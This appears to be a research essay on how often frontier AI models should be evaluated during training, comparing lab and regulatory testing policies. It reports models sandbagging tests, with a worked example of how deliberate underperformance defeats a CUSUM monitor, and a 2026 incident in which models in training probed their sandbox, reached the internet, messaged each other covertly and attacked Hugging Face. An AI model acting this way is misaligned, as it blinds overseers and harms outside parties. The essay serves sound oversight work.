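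Much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could support a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the same scores also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

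If capability jumps but the pace of progress stays the same, the evaluator needs new tests but can keep the old testing interval. If the pace rises to 1.9 times its old rate, the interval should shrink to 53 per cent of its old length, and if it rises to 1.63 times, to 61 per cent. The evaluator has to test much more often under either estimate, so it makes sense to shorten the interval before settling which is right.

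The acceleration may not apply to every capability. Epoch AI, a research group, found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. A fourth benchmark, WeirdML V2, had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. Evaluators should be cautious about applying a doubling time from software to biology or persuasion.

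### Saturated tests and replacement tests

A test becomes saturated when models answer nearly everything correctly. A gain in ability that raises a model's success rate on such a test from 95 to 99 per cent would raise it from 50 to 84 per cent on questions at the model's level. Each of those questions would provide ten times as much information, so a CUSUM would need about 55 of them to detect the gain, compared with about 560 on the saturated test.

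Saturation also makes trends harder to read. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January 2026 task suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so an apparent acceleration near the top of the scale could be a statistical artefact. METR has since introduced harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. Such tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

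Replacing a test changes the measurements too. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different software for running them. It then tested some old models again:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ratio between them | 16 | 59 |

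Neither model had changed, and most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. An evaluator who compared GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would have found a ratio of 25, which neither suite gives when used for both models. To avoid this error, the evaluator can run the old and new tests on the same few checkpoints before retiring the old tests.

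### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

Leaked questions first cause a false alarm and then make real gains harder to detect. If 10 per cent of the questions enter the training data and the model memorises the answers, its success rate rises from 2 to about 12 per cent, which is enough to set off the CUSUM. If the evaluator then accepts 12 per cent as the new baseline, a real jump from 2 to 20 per cent on the other questions raises the overall score only to 28 per cent. Each question then provides about a third as much information about the jump as it would have before the leak.

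A private set of questions like GIM's can expose a leak. In a related check, Ho and colleagues compared abilities estimated from benchmarks that large developers publicise with abilities estimated from other benchmarks. Estimates from the publicised benchmarks were higher by about two months of recent progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. An average over many benchmarks could still hide a serious leak in one of them.

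Models can also learn to recognise tests, and some write that they suspect they are being evaluated. This suspicion doesn't necessarily change their answers, but a model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Moderate sandbagging would defeat the CUSUM in the running example. The CUSUM's total tends to rise only when the success rate is above about 8 per cent. If a model could answer 20 per cent of the questions but deliberately failed three-fifths of those, its score would be 8 per cent and the total would tend to stay near zero. Running more of the same test would help very little. Falling scores on older questions would not prove sandbagging, because a model can also lose an ability during training.

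The evaluator therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation in one test. Transcripts from training and internal use may show the model doing something it failed to do when tested. The evaluator can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. A model that already has the skill should improve after far fewer examples than one that has to learn it. Neither check is certain to expose a model that underperforms skilfully. Both take staff time, so they fit best into the scheduled full evaluations.

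### When to retest old checkpoints and deployed models

As elicitation improves, the measured ability of an unchanged model rises, and its margin below the capability threshold shrinks.

Let m be the measured ability, σ its standard error, θ* the threshold, and e the rate at which better elicitation raises the measured ability of an unchanged model. To keep a one-sided 95 per cent margin for measurement error, the evaluator should retest after a time of

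(θ* − m − 1.64σ) / e

If this is zero or negative, the retest is due now. Suppose the threshold is a 16-hour time horizon, the standard error is half a doubling, and better elicitation doubles an unchanged model's horizon every 12 months. With these invented values, the table shows how much sooner the retest is due as the margin shrinks.

| Last measured horizon | Doublings below the threshold | Retest after |
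|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 | 26 months |
| 4 hours | 2 | 14 months |
| 8 hours | 1 | 2 months |
| 12 hours | 0.4 | Now |

The evaluator can estimate e by keeping one or two reference checkpoints and retesting them whenever the elicitation changes. Since their weights are fixed, any change in their scores beyond noise must come from the test or the elicitation. But elicitation doesn't always improve. When METR ran the same tasks with its old and new software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. The evaluator should therefore keep the best result from any valid set-up, after adjusting for the greater chance of a lucky high score when there are more attempts.

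Elicitation can also improve in sudden steps, which a date calculated from an average rate would miss. Some events should trigger a retest at once:

- a new scaffold or larger token budget clearly raises the current model's score;
- a new test covers a capability that the old tests left out;
- the evaluator finds evidence of sandbagging or a fault in an earlier test.

Deployed models should come first, because users can combine them with the new tools immediately. The strongest stored checkpoint comes next if someone could steal it or resume training from it. The last checkpoint tested in the current run is also worth including, because retesting it shows whether a rise in the newest score comes from the model or from the new elicitation. Screening all three for 20 capabilities at $250 a test would cost $15,000, or 2 per cent of the $750,000 budget in the earlier example. The evaluator can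 then reserve full evaluations for models whose scores have risen by more than noise would explain, which means about six percentage points with 200 fresh questions before and after and a success rate near 10 per cent.

Retesting is possible only if the old model still runs. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in its original dataset, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. A developer can avoid most of these problems by storing each important checkpoint with the testing software, prompts, tools and token limits used to produce its original score.

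## How laboratories and regulators decide when to test

In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers promised to test their models at fixed intervals. All three have since dropped those intervals, and under the rules that replaced them, each company largely decides when to test. Each rule can be judged by how long a dangerous capability could go unnoticed under it.

### The early rules

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, called for tests after a twofold rise. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

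Suppose a 100-day run uses compute at a constant rate, and on day 10 it matches the effective compute of the last model tested. The compute rules alone would give these schedules:

| Rule | Tests during the run | Longest gap, with a final test on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, twofold | Days 20, 40 and 80 | 40 days |
| Anthropic, fourfold | Day 40 | 60 days |
| Google DeepMind, sixfold | Day 60 | 50 days |

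The sixfold rule beats the fourfold one here only because its single test happens to fall nearer the middle of the remaining run.

Anthropic paired its testing interval with a safety buffer, meaning to set its alarms low enough that a model that triggered one would still need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm on day 10 would be tested again on day 40 and reach the dangerous level on day 60, leaving 20 days for testing and a response. This works if ability grows smoothly with compute. If a capability emerges suddenly, the earlier test may have nothing to detect, and the buffer gives no protection.

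In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the time limit to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month limit had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The company also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. On its policy web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step.

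The longer interval could shorten or lengthen the average delay in detecting a capability, depending on how unreliable the rushed tests were. With perfect tests, the average delay is 1.5 months at the old three-month interval and 3 months at the new six-month one. If rushed tests miss a capability at random and careful tests never do, the six-month interval is better only when rushed tests miss more than a third of the time. If poor elicitation makes rushed tests miss the same capability every time, the six-month interval is better. Anthropic published no miss rates, so outsiders can't tell which case applied.

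### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since 8 July has no testing interval. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also has to publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

- it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed;
- it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days.

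The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for it. A Risk Report can also describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after that date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months. At METR's latest estimated rate, the length of task that frontier models can complete would grow almost fourfold in that time.

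Anthropic's Risk Reports cover released models and some models in internal use, but not undeployed checkpoints, so its policy sets no maximum delay for a capability that emerges during training. In practice, Anthropic did test several snapshots of Mythos Preview during training, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring during training and a review before internal use. The report also lists sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

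Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, see the report after approval. Their consent is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies already pose.

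One threshold in the policy, for AI that automates AI research, can be met before any model shows that capability. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, plausibly caused by AI, in the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the decision rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

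A threshold based on forecasts can give advance warning only if the company makes the forecast in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the announcement came almost four months late. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration immediately.

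### OpenAI's thresholds, stages and training flags

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi welcomed the first version's separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The distinction affects when to test. A developer can test for High capability shortly before release, but only tests during training can show that a half-trained model has become Critical.

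In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises automated evaluations that staff can run more often, because better reasoning now lets the company improve models without a major new training run. The current framework sets no fixed interval between evaluations, in compute or months. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

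After the security incidents of 2026, OpenAI put more emphasis on evidence from training itself. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

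OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. Reviewing a model only when it moves to the next stage could still leave a new capability undetected for months, because a model can spend that long in the research stage.

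OpenAI also describes a more continuous measure in its account of how it measures alignment. It tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning, which help staff decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The flags come from the training episodes, so no separate test is necessary and the gap between observations is short. However, OpenAI doesn't specify in the account a number of flags at which a run must stop, so the decision is left to staff judgement.

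Flags also record only what a model does, which may be less than it can do. A model that becomes much better at hacking but never misuses the skill raises no flag. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next. The company therefore still needs to test capabilities during training.

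OpenAI's newest safeguards include one fixed trigger. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet.

### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind removed both of its numerical testing intervals in the second version of its framework, in February 2025. It promised instead to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional gain. The company sets an "alert threshold" for each early-warning test, low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. Anthropic's buffer works the same way and has the same weakness, because both require a forecast of how much the model can improve between rounds. Without a stated interval,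 an outsider can't check whether DeepMind's margin is wide enough.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members decide which models need more thorough testing. Developers commonly have three types of assessment to choose from:

1. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe.
2. If that can't settle the matter, a bottleneck assessment tests for specific skills that stand between an attacker and serious harm, such as laboratory technique.
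3. If no bottleneck remains, a threat simulation tests how much the model helps people carry out a large part of an attack scenario.

The Forum notes that real assessments are often less orderly. The timing of tests depends on planned increases in model size, the type of risk and how easily the developer could reverse a deployment. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first scores are close to a level of concern. They can also measure perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks give useful results.

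This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but the relative assessment could miss a sudden, narrow gain. A model can match its predecessor on general benchmarks and still be much better at one dangerous task. The Forum recognises this and suggests asking domain experts to look for such cases. It also advises assessing a model separately when it gains a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer, even if its benchmark scores are lower than before. The Forum does not set a maximum time between tests.

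### Rules in Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets each signatory choose the trigger points at which it runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. The developer can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing power at the time of use, or the model's tools and permissions. It has to describe and justify them in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office. It also carries out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. For its most capable models on the market, it normally updates its report to the Office at least every six months.

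The Code therefore doesn't cap the delay during training, but it requires the developer to justify its schedule to a regulator. Outsiders see less than the regulator does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. The summary also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law.

California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". According to Transformer, companies file these reports privately with the state's emergency office, where one adviser reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for the reports' contents, and the state can't order a company to act on them. An earlier draft would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it.

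| Rule or guidance | What starts a test or report | Longest permitted gap | Do results change the schedule? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reporting dates; a much more capable release; a finding of greater internal risk | Six months between reports; no limit for tests | Yes, an extra analysis within 30 days of a finding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
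| OpenAI | Planned deployment; signs of a threshold; concern over training flags | No fixed limit | Yes, by judgement | Company leadership, with advice |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular rounds; a possible exceptional gain | No stated limit | Yes, at alert thresholds | Internal safety councils |
| Frontier Model Forum | Planned growth in scale; early signs of new capability | No limit | Yes, through deeper tests | Each developer |
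| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points chosen by the developer; market release | Set by the developer; normally six months between reports on top models | Yes, if new evidence undermines the last assessment | Developer, with oversight by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Reporting dates | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Not required | Developer |

These rules specify numerical intervals only between reports, and none of them limits how many days of training can pass without a test.

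### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first account described an escape during a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI researchers later revealed that the trouble had started in training two months earlier. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* gives the dates:

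| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A model in training starts probing the limits of its sealed environment | 0 |
| 26 May | A model reaches the internet | 18 |
| 26 June | An agent takes control of an internal server | 49 |
| About 3 July | The server crashes, and staff discover a problem | 56 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports that it has stopped an attack | 69 |
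| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 74 |

This was misbehaviour, and it isn't clear when the models gained the skills behind it. But a serious change can go unnoticed for a long time, and all 74 days would have fitted between two tests under a three-month rule. If staff had sampled the right transcripts every week and understood them, they would have found the first attempts by 15 May, eleven days before a model got online.

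Staff first discovered the problem because the server crashed, and they misjudged its extent. They repaired the weaknesses and resumed training without noticing that the models had been passing messages to one another. Within days the models had broken in again, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. After an alarm, the developer needs to search the stored records before restarting the run, to find out when the behaviour began and what else the models did.

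Speed of response was a much smaller part of the problem. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but nobody would have given that instruction in May and June because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The automatic halt when a model gets online is the more useful change, at least for this type of failure. After another model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

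Outside reporting did not substitute for detection. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, argued that the incident seemingly wouldn't be reportable under California, New York or Illinois law. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May 2026. It suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

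### How often is too often?

Frequent tests require money and staff time, and Anthropic's experience shows that a tight deadline can lower the quality of each test. A two-stage schedule, with frequent automated screening and occasional full evaluations, removes much of the conflict between testing often and testing well. OpenAI's automated evaluations and Anthropic's tests of snapshots both follow this pattern, although neither company's policy sets how often they must run.

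Tests can also slow training, mostly when developers pause the run after an alarm. The earlier example of 2,000 screening checks produced about six false alarms in a 100-day run. Pausing for one day to retest after each would add about 6 days. If each alarm led to a halt as long as OpenAI's in September, the run would take about 166 days. Training can usually continue during a retest if the developer restricts what the model can reach.

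Alarm fatigue is harder to measure. If only one capability emerges in that example, six of the seven alarms will be false, and staff may start to dismiss them. If they ignore half of all alarms, a test that detects 90 per cent of emergences will lead them to act on only 45 per cent. Laboratories seem to have published no figures on how staff respond to repeated alarms, so the worry is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Repeating each positive test with fresh questions would remove most of the false alarms that come from chance, and is a better remedy than running fewer tests.

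### Fixed rules or discretion

One argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can check whether a laboratory followed them. Anthropic could admit to being three days late in 2024 because its policy contained a deadline. Its current policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but a reviewer can't find a test late if it had no due date. Fixed rules also protect evaluators from pressure to postpone a test when a run is behind schedule or a competitor has just released a model.

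Anthropic argues for flexibility because fixed methods go out of date. It found that tests specified in advance could miss new risks or raise alarms well short of the real danger, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Compute is also an incomplete measure now that so much progress comes after pretraining. These are good reasons to let evaluators choose the tests, but weaker reasons for having no maximum interval between tests.

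A company can also change its own fixed rules. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic had, however, always called the policy a living document. A published testing interval therefore reassures outsiders only as far as they believe the company will keep to it when it becomes inconvenient.

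OpenAI's leaders have proposed thresholds that would apply across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site, describes a plan in which a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to track throughout training, so a threshold based on it would reveal a general improvement with very little delay. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Like the loss, it would also fail to reveal a jump in one narrow skill.

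A mixed rule would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. The developer would publish the longest permitted gap between screenings and between full evaluations, and its evaluators would choose the tests and could test sooner. Outsiders could check that tests took place on time, but they would need access to the company's records to judge the quality of the tests. At the earlier price of $250 per test, screening 20 capabilities every week of a 100-day run would cost about $70,000, or 9 per cent of the $750,000 budget.

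### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would place independent evaluators inside frontier companies with "employee-like access". The evaluators could work for the government or for private organisations it licenses, on the model of bank supervision, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

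The other proposals would add fixed points for testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Fourteen days allows two week-long evaluations in sequence, and 60 to 90 days allows eight to twelve. But the wait begins only after training, so it does not shorten delays during the run.

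Embedded evaluators could help with those delays if they saw results as they arrived. They could ask why a suspicious score had not led to a further test and hear from staff about problems that no test covers. This would make the company's discretion easier to check, because independent evaluators would know what the company knew when it decided to wait.

OpenAI started a programme of this kind in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive checkpoints, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These two projects come closest to independent observation of a model while it is still changing.

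The assessors have narrower access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

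Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes the limits partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk assessments and audits will be very effective, since a company could satisfy the letter of the law with a report that reveals little. An evaluator who sees test results as they arrive is harder to mislead than one who reads a finished report. But if the company chooses which results to share, or can delay a conversation, the evaluator will still raise the alarm late.
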